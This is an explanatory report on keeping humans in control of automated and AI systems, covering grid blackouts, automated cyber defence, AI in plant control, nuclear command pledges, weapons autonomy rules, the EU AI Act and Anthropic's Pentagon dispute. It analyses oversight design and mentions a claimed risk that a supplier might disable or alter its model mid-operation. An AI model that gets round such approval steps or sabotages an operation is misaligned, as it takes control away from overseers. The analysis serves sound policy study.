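| Condition | Voltage ÷ current | Impedance | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 200,000 V ÷ 1,000 A | 200 ohms | Stays closed |
| Distant short circuit | 150,000 V ÷ 2,500 A | 60 ohms | Trips |
| Severe overload, low voltage | 180,000 V ÷ 2,000 A | 90 ohms | Trips |

The relay operated as set, but with those settings it could not distinguish an overloaded line from a faulty one. Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped in the same way, each adding to the load on the remaining lines. By 16:13 at least 508 generating units had shut down.

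Automatic protection disconnected lines too readily, since an overloaded line can often keep running for a while before it heats up and sags into a tree. The official investigators thought that without these trips the grid might have held for 15 minutes to an hour, perhaps long enough for operators to notice and disconnect some customers. They also found that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped could have averted the blackout. The local utility had no automatic load shedding, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

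### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 involved a different quantity, voltage, and developed even faster. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two from countries that did not lose power. Most of the times and figures below come from the panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026); the last line comes from REE.

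| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish system collapses |

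The whole sequence took 27 seconds. Many Spanish power plants were holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Each time the voltage got too high for a plant's protection, the plant disconnected and stopped absorbing reactive power. The voltage then rose further, and the next plant disconnected.

Some of these plants should have stayed on. REE calls the Granada trip incorrect because the voltage on the main grid there was below 418 kilovolts (kV), well within limits. REE has an interest in blaming the power plants, but the panel also found faults in the plants' protection systems. Digital Substation, a trade publication, cites the full report as showing that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements. The requirements themselves left little margin, because Spain let its main grid run at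 up to 435 kV and some plants only had to stay connected up to that voltage, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

Load shedding then began as designed, and may have made matters worse. REE reports that the shedding disconnected about 2,600 MW of pumps and 1,402 MW of customers connected directly to the main grid, along with others on local networks. Cutting demand helps restore the frequency but raises the voltage, and REE says this spread the voltage problem into the northern half of the country. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, agrees that load shedding can sometimes worsen excess voltage. REE and the power companies disagree about much else, so this point is probably sound. The panel concluded only that the shedding could not stop a collapse that excess voltage was driving.

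The part of the system that people did control was too slow, which weakens the case for putting people back in charge. Operators could lower the voltage by connecting large coils called shunt reactors. At 12:32 about 58% of the coils' capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E found that the operators could not connect the rest in time. They had disconnected some of the coils minutes earlier, when swings in the power flow were pushing the voltage down. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. The panel recommends automating the coils, checking every plant's protection settings, and redesigning load shedding to take account of voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first of its kind, which helps explain why defences built for a shortage of power were not suited to it.

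### Guessing at intent

Automated cyber defence works on the same principle as the relay. Software monitors network traffic and responds when it matches a known attack or departs from a learned pattern of normal behaviour. It may block a message, lock an account, or cut a computer off from the network. Many control system owners allow it only to raise an alarm, and some commercial products include a mode in which a person must confirm each block.

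Unlike a relay, the software cannot measure the danger directly, because the danger lies in the sender's intent. An order to open a breaker consists of the same few bytes whether it comes from the operator or from someone who has stolen the operator's password. The software therefore has to infer intent from clues such as the time, the computer used and the order's place in a sequence. These clues are least reliable during an emergency. An engineer who logs in at three in the morning and rewrites a controller's settings looks much like an intruder, but may be the only person who can stop a tank from overflowing.

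Rarity makes the inference harder, as it did for the Patriot batteries in 2003. Suppose, with invented figures, that a utility's control network carries 100,000 commands a year and that 10 of them are malicious. The software catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

- malicious commands blocked: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- legitimate commands blocked: 99,990 × 0.001 = about 100

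Around ten of every eleven blocked commands would then be legitimate, even with software that most buyers would consider excellent. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to make this comparison between false alarms and the base rate of true ones before they rely on an AI system's results.

### What a false positive costs

A false positive on an office network is usually a nuisance, though sometimes a large one. In April 2010 an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to flag a vital Windows file as a virus, and thousands of computers kept restarting.

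In a plant, losing a computer or a data link can also trigger the physical protection. In March 2008 an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia updated a computer on the office network. When it restarted, it reset data on the control network, and the plant's safety system treated the missing readings as a loss of cooling water. The reactor tripped and stayed off for 48 hours. No attacker was involved, but a cyber defence that cut the same link would have had the same effect. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a 900 MW reactor loses about $2.2 million of sales in that time. The reactor tripped safely, but many industrial processes cannot be stopped suddenly without harm. Aluminium can solidify in a smelter that loses power for several hours, and some chemical reactions run out of control if the cooling or stirring stops.

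Disconnecting only the network does not itself stop the machines, but it can cut off data they need. For example, a pump that fills a water tower several kilometres away may receive the tower's level reading over the network. If a cyber defence cuts the connection, the pump must either keep running, and perhaps flood the site, or stop, and let the tower drain until the taps lose pressure. The controller's designer has to choose between these in advance, although the right choice may depend on whether the town needs water to fight a fire that day.

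People face the same uncertainty. In May 2021, staff at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, found a ransom note on an office computer and shut the pipeline down within about 75 minutes, before they knew how far the attackers had got. The attackers are not known to have reached the pipeline's controls. The shutdown lasted about five days, and filling stations ran out of fuel. It may still have been the right decision given what the staff knew, but software that makes such decisions in milliseconds would have even less information.

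It is reasonable to let software block traffic automatically at the boundary with the office network, where a mistake mostly causes delays, but to have it only raise alarms next to the machines. The drawback is that an intruder who has already reached the controls can keep acting until a person reads the alarm and believes it. At the Saudi plant that Triton struck, staff mistook an attack for a technical fault.

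### Where the safeguards collide

Air gaps conflict with automated cyber defence because software that recognises attacks needs outside information about new ones. An outward data diode lets an analyst or an AI system elsewhere study the plant's records, but not block anything inside the plant. A defence that blocks attacks by itself has to run inside the gap, where it becomes outdated unless staff carry in updates by hand.

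A permanent connection for updates creates its own risk. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update directly to customers' machines over the internet, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. A plant that carried updates in by hand and tested them on a spare computer first would have found the fault before installing the update on its other computers.

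Automatic isolation can also cut off the human supervisor. Suppose the unstaffed substation has software that drops the link to the control centre when it detects suspicious commands. The relays still clear short circuits, but the operator can no longer read the current or open a breaker. A slow overload that a person would have dealt with in minutes therefore continues until something trips. An attacker who knows the rule can send obviously hostile traffic to fifty substations at once, causing the software to disconnect them all from the control centre.

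The CI Fortify plans avoid much of this because people decide when to disconnect and can post staff at the sites first. Owners can build some of that caution into an automatic scheme. They can keep an outward data diode running, so that readings still arrive after commands stop, and limit how many sites the software may isolate before a person must approve the next one. Neither measure lets the operator act on the readings remotely, so somebody still has to drive to the site to do that.

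That person also has to know what to do. In December 2015 attackers remotely opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews went to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the companies still had enough people who were used to manual switching. A utility that has cut its field crews since adopting remote control would probably take longer, and might not discover this until it was attacked.

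### The December 2025 guidance on AI

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025), voluntary guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, addresses these problems. It treats predictive models and large language models differently. Predictive models trained on sensor data are already common near the machines, and some modern controllers run small ones to spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used in business offices, at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model.

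The agencies write in the guidance that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT, because they can fabricate plausible but false information. They also note that engineers usually build some randomness into the output, so the same input may produce different answers. Models have become much more capable since then, but that does not remove the difficulty. An engineer can test a relay's whole rule in an afternoon, but nobody can test a language model that completely, however good its answers are on average.

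The agencies want plants to send the data an AI system needs out of the control network, rather than let the system retrieve it through a standing inward connection, which an attacker could also use. Some equipment now comes with AI built in and may need the internet to work, so the agencies tell buyers to ask whether it can run on site and whether they can switch off the AI features.

They advise owners to limit what AI may do to the equipment without a human in the loop, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". If an AI system does change control logic, they suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a threshold or a separate sensor disagrees. Every such system should be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual work, and the owner should decide in advance how poor its performance can get before it does.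 Logs should let investigators tell the AI system's actions from a person's.

The agencies also warn that false alarms tire and distract operators, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant without it. They recommend training people to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses.

In their worked example, a fictional company uses AI with read-only access to data to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. This is an easy case, because a person has a month to check each warning and the main consequence of a wrong one is replacing a part too early. The advice is harder to apply when there is less time to check. Still, the recommendations suggest a workable way to divide tasks by speed. Fixed logic keeps the tasks that take milliseconds, and AI gets slower ones, where a person has time to object and a relay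 or safety controller still backs up both the AI and the person.

### AI that already controls equipment

Google's data centres are the best-documented case. From 2016 an AI system from its DeepMind laboratory recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to use them. In 2018 the company announced that the system was making the changes itself. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and picks those predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

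The operators are on the loop, and several features make their position stronger than that of a crew watching a missile defence:

- The local control system checks each instruction against limits that the operators have set, and these are narrower than the equipment could stand.
- The AI system discards actions whose outcome it cannot predict with enough confidence.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and ordinary automatic rules take over.
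- Five minutes between decisions is long enough for a person to notice a bad one and do something about it.

This meets most of what the agencies later asked for. The exception is that the AI system runs in the cloud and sends instructions back into the building, which requires the kind of inward connection they advise against. Google owns both ends of the link and can guard it well, but a small water utility that rented a similar service would be letting another company's computers operate its pumps.

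In early 2022, the engineering company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let an AI system control a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them, at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. The system was trained on a simulator of the plant before it moved any real valves. The plant adopted it permanently after the trial.

The companies chose this column because conventional automation could not manage it, and experienced operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. The AI system therefore saves labour, but if it fails, the plant lacks the usual fallback of a conventional controller. It has to stop the column or rely on operators who now get much less practice at controlling it.

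## What laws, directives and pledges require

The December 2025 guidance on AI in control systems is voluntary, so plant owners may ignore it. Governments have issued more firmly worded texts on nuclear weapons, other weapons and some infrastructure, but several of these are not binding either. The protection a text gives depends on what it requires, who can waive it, and whether anyone outside the organisation can check compliance.

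### Nuclear pledges from 2022 to 2026

In January 2021, a commission advising the US government recommended that nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association has since collected statements on human control from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not from Israel or North Korea.

A nuclear strike involves at least three stages. Sensors and analysts inform the leader, the leader decides, and a chain of people and machines carries out the order. The pledges differ in which of these stages they cover.

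| Text | What it keeps human | Informing | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same actions, with a human "in the loop" | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| US and China, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | No |
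| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | No | Implied | Yes |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | No |
| US report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Russian report to the same conference | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

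Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false alarm in 1983, worked in the informing stage. A state could replace every officer in his position with software and still keep a pledge that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leader would then make the final choice based on a warning that no person had checked.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's early AI programme Project Maven, thinks this is the more serious danger. Shanahan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that governments can fairly easily forbid a machine to launch, but that AI may give leaders false confidence in what they are told. That AI may be outside the nuclear forces, because many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into the over 100 separate nuclear command systems that the Air Force alone owns. A leader may not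 know that a language model drafted part of an assessment. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. None of the pledges requires this, although the broader ones could be read that way.

The American wording has also changed slightly. In 2022 the United States promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In 2026 it promised one "in all cases" but dropped the reference to critical actions. The Arms Control Association treats this as the same policy, and it may be. Read strictly, though, the 2022 wording requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in each stage might satisfy the 2026 wording.

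Section 1638 is the only statute in the table, so a president cannot withdraw it unilaterally. But it states a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action, and the passage provides for no penalty or inspector. A positive human action can also be as small as a crew member turning a key on a valid order, even if nobody had good reason to believe the warning that led to the order.

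Commenting on a UN resolution of December 2024, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The complaint is partly fair, since governments that disagree about what a phrase requires can all sign it, but Russia's own term, "decisive role", is no clearer. If vagueness were the only obstacle, governments could negotiate definitions, but the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle of human control into practice or enforce it.

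### Perimeter and the officers in the bunker

The Soviet Union showed how much of a nuclear strike a state can automate while still keeping a person in the loop. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed the leadership. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on interviews with people who worked on it. The sequence was roughly this:

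1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff activated the system, which gave permission in advance.
2. A network of sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. The system checked whether its links to the leadership still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
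5. If those officers went ahead, they launched special rockets that flew across the country and broadcast launch orders by radio to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Soviet designers had considered a version without the officers, and by Hoffman's account the leadership rejected it. Some other descriptions of Perimeter do not include the officers, and outsiders cannot inspect the system to check. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

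With the officers in place, Perimeter has a human in the loop in the ordinary sense, because the rockets do not launch until a person acts. It would probably also satisfy the US–China wording of 2024, since people give the advance permission and make the last choice. The broader wording is harder to satisfy, because machines do most of the informing and nearly all of the executing after step 5.

The officers' decision would have been a poor substitute for real approval. They would have had only minutes to decide, instruments that all belonged to the same system, and no superior to call, because lost contact was one of the conditions for asking them. Their training presumably prepared them to go ahead, though unlike a machine, they might still have refused. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, also argued that the system made war less likely, because a leader who knew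 that retaliation was certain could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. That is a real benefit, but it came from the automation, and the officers added little to it.

### Why states cannot check each other's pledges

A promise to keep a person in the loop is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because it concerns software and procedure, which satellites cannot photograph. Under New START, the US–Russian arms treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a particular missile.

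An inspector would need to examine the command system itself, and no state would allow that, because the same knowledge would help an enemy disable the system. Even if a state did allow it, the inspector could not be sure that the program on display was the one in use, or that engineers would not replace it the following week. The inspector might see an officer at a console with an approval button, but could not easily tell whether the system had a second mode that worked without the officer, and could not learn how carefully the officer would think in a crisis.

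A state that keeps its pledge therefore has no good way to prove it. This matters because, as Shanahan notes, the mere perception that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch procedures, but he expected this to become more likely without agreements or norms.

Short of verification, governments could tell each other which stages their pledges cover, describe their procedures for handling a false alarm, or keep a communication line open for asking about one. This would at least show whether two governments mean the same thing by the same words.

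### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's rule for other weapons is the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase requires people to be involved in broader decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but doesn't require them to control it manually. Under that reading, someone can assess an area and send in a weapon that then picks its own targets.

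The directive therefore allows humans to be in, on or out of the loop. Its main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military uses it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews.

The directive exempts supervised weapons such as Phalanx from the review when they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an "urgent military need".

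Congress can check some of this after the fact. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Earlier acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. None of these requirements gives Congress a veto, and notice of a waiver could arrive after a short war has ended.

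The secretary of defense can also rewrite the directive. Pete Hegseth, who holds that office under the title Secretary of War, took a different tone in an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senators still started from the 2023 directive when they drafted new rules that June, and in July Tan argued for updating its definitions rather than overhauling them.

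### The Senate committee's draft for 2027

Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year, and legislators use it to put policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and say more about what human judgment involves. The systems it covers would have to:

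- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an action;
- have a fail-safe that returns control to a person;
- give the people in control adequate data for monitoring;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The draft also contains the phrase "ultimate human responsibility". In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) trace it to Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted people to keep authority over lethal force.

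A person who supervises a system and can end its actions is on the loop. Nothing in the list requires that person to approve each target, and the right to intervene would be of very little use against a supersonic missile. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The requirement to keep records may prove the most useful, because investigators could then establish how long a reviewer looked at a target and what the software had shown.

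The draft is stricter on nuclear weapons. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", whereas section 1638 only sets a policy. But the ban would cover only that decision, and the committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting too.

Under the draft, the Pentagon's office for operational testing would check whether the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funds by two-thirds. The draft would also set up a register of failures and near misses. If crews reported these incidents and someone read the reports, the register could reveal patterns like Patriot's before they killed anyone.

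The committee's text became the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) on 15 June. Campaigners were still pressing for the safeguards in the autumn, for example in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The final text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Its titles on procurement and research include sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Neither title contains the committee's framework, so whether it binds the Pentagon depends on the later titles and on the bill becoming law. The June draft is evidence of what a Senate committee, with Republican agreement, was willing to ask for.

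### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draw up elements of an "instrument" on these weapons, without deciding whether it would be a binding treaty. The group was to report to the convention's review conference in 2026.

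The mandate allowed the talks to produce only elements for a later negotiation, and states would then have to agree, sign and ratify a treaty. The talks also work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The group's draft relied on the term "context-appropriate" human judgment and control, one of several that Russia rejects as undefined.

In December 2024, 166 states in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Assembly resolutions do not bind states. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, but the law of war applies to them as it does to other weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it does not specify that a person must approve each attack.

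Campaigners could take the negotiation outside the convention, as they did with landmines in the 1990s. A majority could then agree on strict rules quickly, but probably without the states that build most of the weapons. Such a treaty would also face the same verification problem as the nuclear pledges.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In civilian infrastructure, it classifies AI as "high-risk" when used as a safety component in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and Article 14 sets out the human oversight that high-risk systems need.

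The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

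Another article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these provisions come closer than any of the military texts to describing a person who actually makes the decisions.

The stop button required by the EU AI Act lets a person halt a system, but the Act does not generally require that person's approval before the system acts. Article 14 requires confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. An AI system that opens valves at a waterworks needs no such confirmation. The Act also leaves the designer to define "a safe state", which is a serious gap for a power grid, where disconnecting equipment may spread the failure.

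The Act is weaker still on automated cyber defence. Its introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the high-risk category for infrastructure. Software that cuts off a substation when it detects a possible intrusion may therefore escape Article 14, even if a mistake would disrupt the physical plant.

The makers of most high-risk infrastructure systems assess their own compliance. National authorities can demand documents, investigate and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. They can also allow a system to be used before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life or important infrastructure.

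The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for infrastructure until 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Systems on the market before the duties begin are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly. Since control equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, some plants could run exempt AI systems well into the 2030s.

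### Network separation at reactors and on the grid

The strictest civilian rules on separation apply to American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its cybersecurity rule in 2009, a year after an update to an office computer shut down the Hatch reactor. The rule requires "high assurance" that digital systems for safety, security and emergency response are protected against attack. Plants may choose their own method, but the commission's guidance describes nested levels, with the most important systems innermost. Data may flow out of the inner levels but not back in. Plants have commonly achieved this with data diodes or by leaving the systems unconnected.

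The guidance is optional in principle, but in practice a plant writes a cybersecurity plan that becomes a condition of its licence once the commission approves it. Inspectors then visit to check that the plant follows the plan. They can examine a diode and trace its cables, so this is one of the few rules in the field whose central requirement an outsider can verify by looking.

Reactor rules also require human approval for some actions. Only licensed operators may work the controls, and anyone who wants to use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Automatic shutdown is exempt. In an emergency, staff may depart from the licence when public safety immediately requires it, but a senior licensed operator must approve the departure first.

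In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to overhaul its regulations, including its security rules, with final versions due in November 2026. Nuclear plants' obligations may therefore loosen, although data diodes already installed will keep blocking inbound traffic until someone removes them.

The high-voltage grid has less demanding rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and federal regulators approve them. A utility must set up an electronic perimeter around its more important control systems and route outside traffic through defined access points, which block everything the utility has not specifically allowed. Engineers who connect remotely must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in at least two ways.

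The standards require controlled connections rather than an air gap, and a firewall can meet that requirement. Less important sites have lighter duties, and the standards mostly don't cover local distribution networks. Auditors visit every few years, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. In exceptional circumstances defined by the standards, such as a natural disaster or a risk of injury, a utility may decide on its own to suspend some of the requirements.

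American water utilities have faced even fewer requirements. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Several states and the utilities' associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. In July 2026 attackers found more than 100 exposed water systems in an industry where nobody had been routinely checking for modems.

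### Anthropic, the Pentagon and oversight by contract

Where the law leaves a gap, a supplier can try to fill it by contract. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did so with the US military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans.

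In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

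The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law decide what the military may do, and that a company nobody elected should not add its own rules. The government also argued in court that a supplier with such rules might disable or alter its model during an operation if it thought the military had crossed a line, so a commander could not safely rely on the model.

Anthropic answered that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that it could not access the military's isolated networks to switch anything off. This lack of access gives the Pentagon less reason to fear sabotage, but it also means that the company could not easily check whether the military was keeping the terms.

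"Any lawful use" would permit a wide range of uses, because neither American statute nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each shot. At about the same time, OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract that bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause forbids only what the government already forbids, and the department can change its own policy. An argument in the Pentagon's favour is that Anthropic could also change its terms, for commercial reasons and without a vote in Congress.

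Courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The government may not punish a supplier for the terms it offers, but it may reject them. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the order leaves the military free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

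Fortune's *Judge* (2026) describes a second case as separate and narrower. In that case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk covered by a 2018 law on procurement security.

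Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of bad motive. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

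Whoever wins, the contract has already failed as a way of keeping a person in control of American weapons. It let one company withhold its model, but the customer could buy another. If the Washington ruling stands, the next supplier considering such a clause will also have to weigh the risk of exclusion.

### The rules against the four conditions

The table below rates each text against the four conditions for an un-bypassable approval step. The ratings reflect what the text requires, which may differ from what people do. "Partly" means that a requirement is vague or applies only to some cases. The Senate draft and the directive get partial credit in the middle columns because they require testing and protection against interference, but neither requires a mechanism simple enough to test completely.

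The reactor rules score best because they govern one kind of machine, which has a known safe state and which inspectors can check in person. None of these texts requires a state to build anything like the permissive action link, the coded lock inside a nuclear weapon, even though engineers have known how to make one since the 1960s.

| Rule | Every route passes through approval | System cannot alter it | Small enough to verify | A person actually decides | Who can set it aside |
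|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French nuclear pledge, 2022 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Each government |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | No | No | No | Partly | Either government |
| Section 1638 | Partly | No | No | No | Congress |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | The deputy secretary by waiver, the secretary by rewriting it |
| Senate committee's draft, June 2026 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Congress, which may never enact it |
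| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, mostly a veto | No | No | Largely | National authorities, for exceptional reasons |
| US reactor rules | Partly, with automatic shutdown exempt | Largely, against network attack | Yes, for one-way links | Largely | The commission, or a senior operator in an emergency |
| US grid standards on separation | No approval required | Partly | No | Not covered | The utility, in exceptional circumstances |
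| Anthropic's contract terms | No, one product only | No | No | Not covered | Anthropic, or a customer who buys elsewhere |
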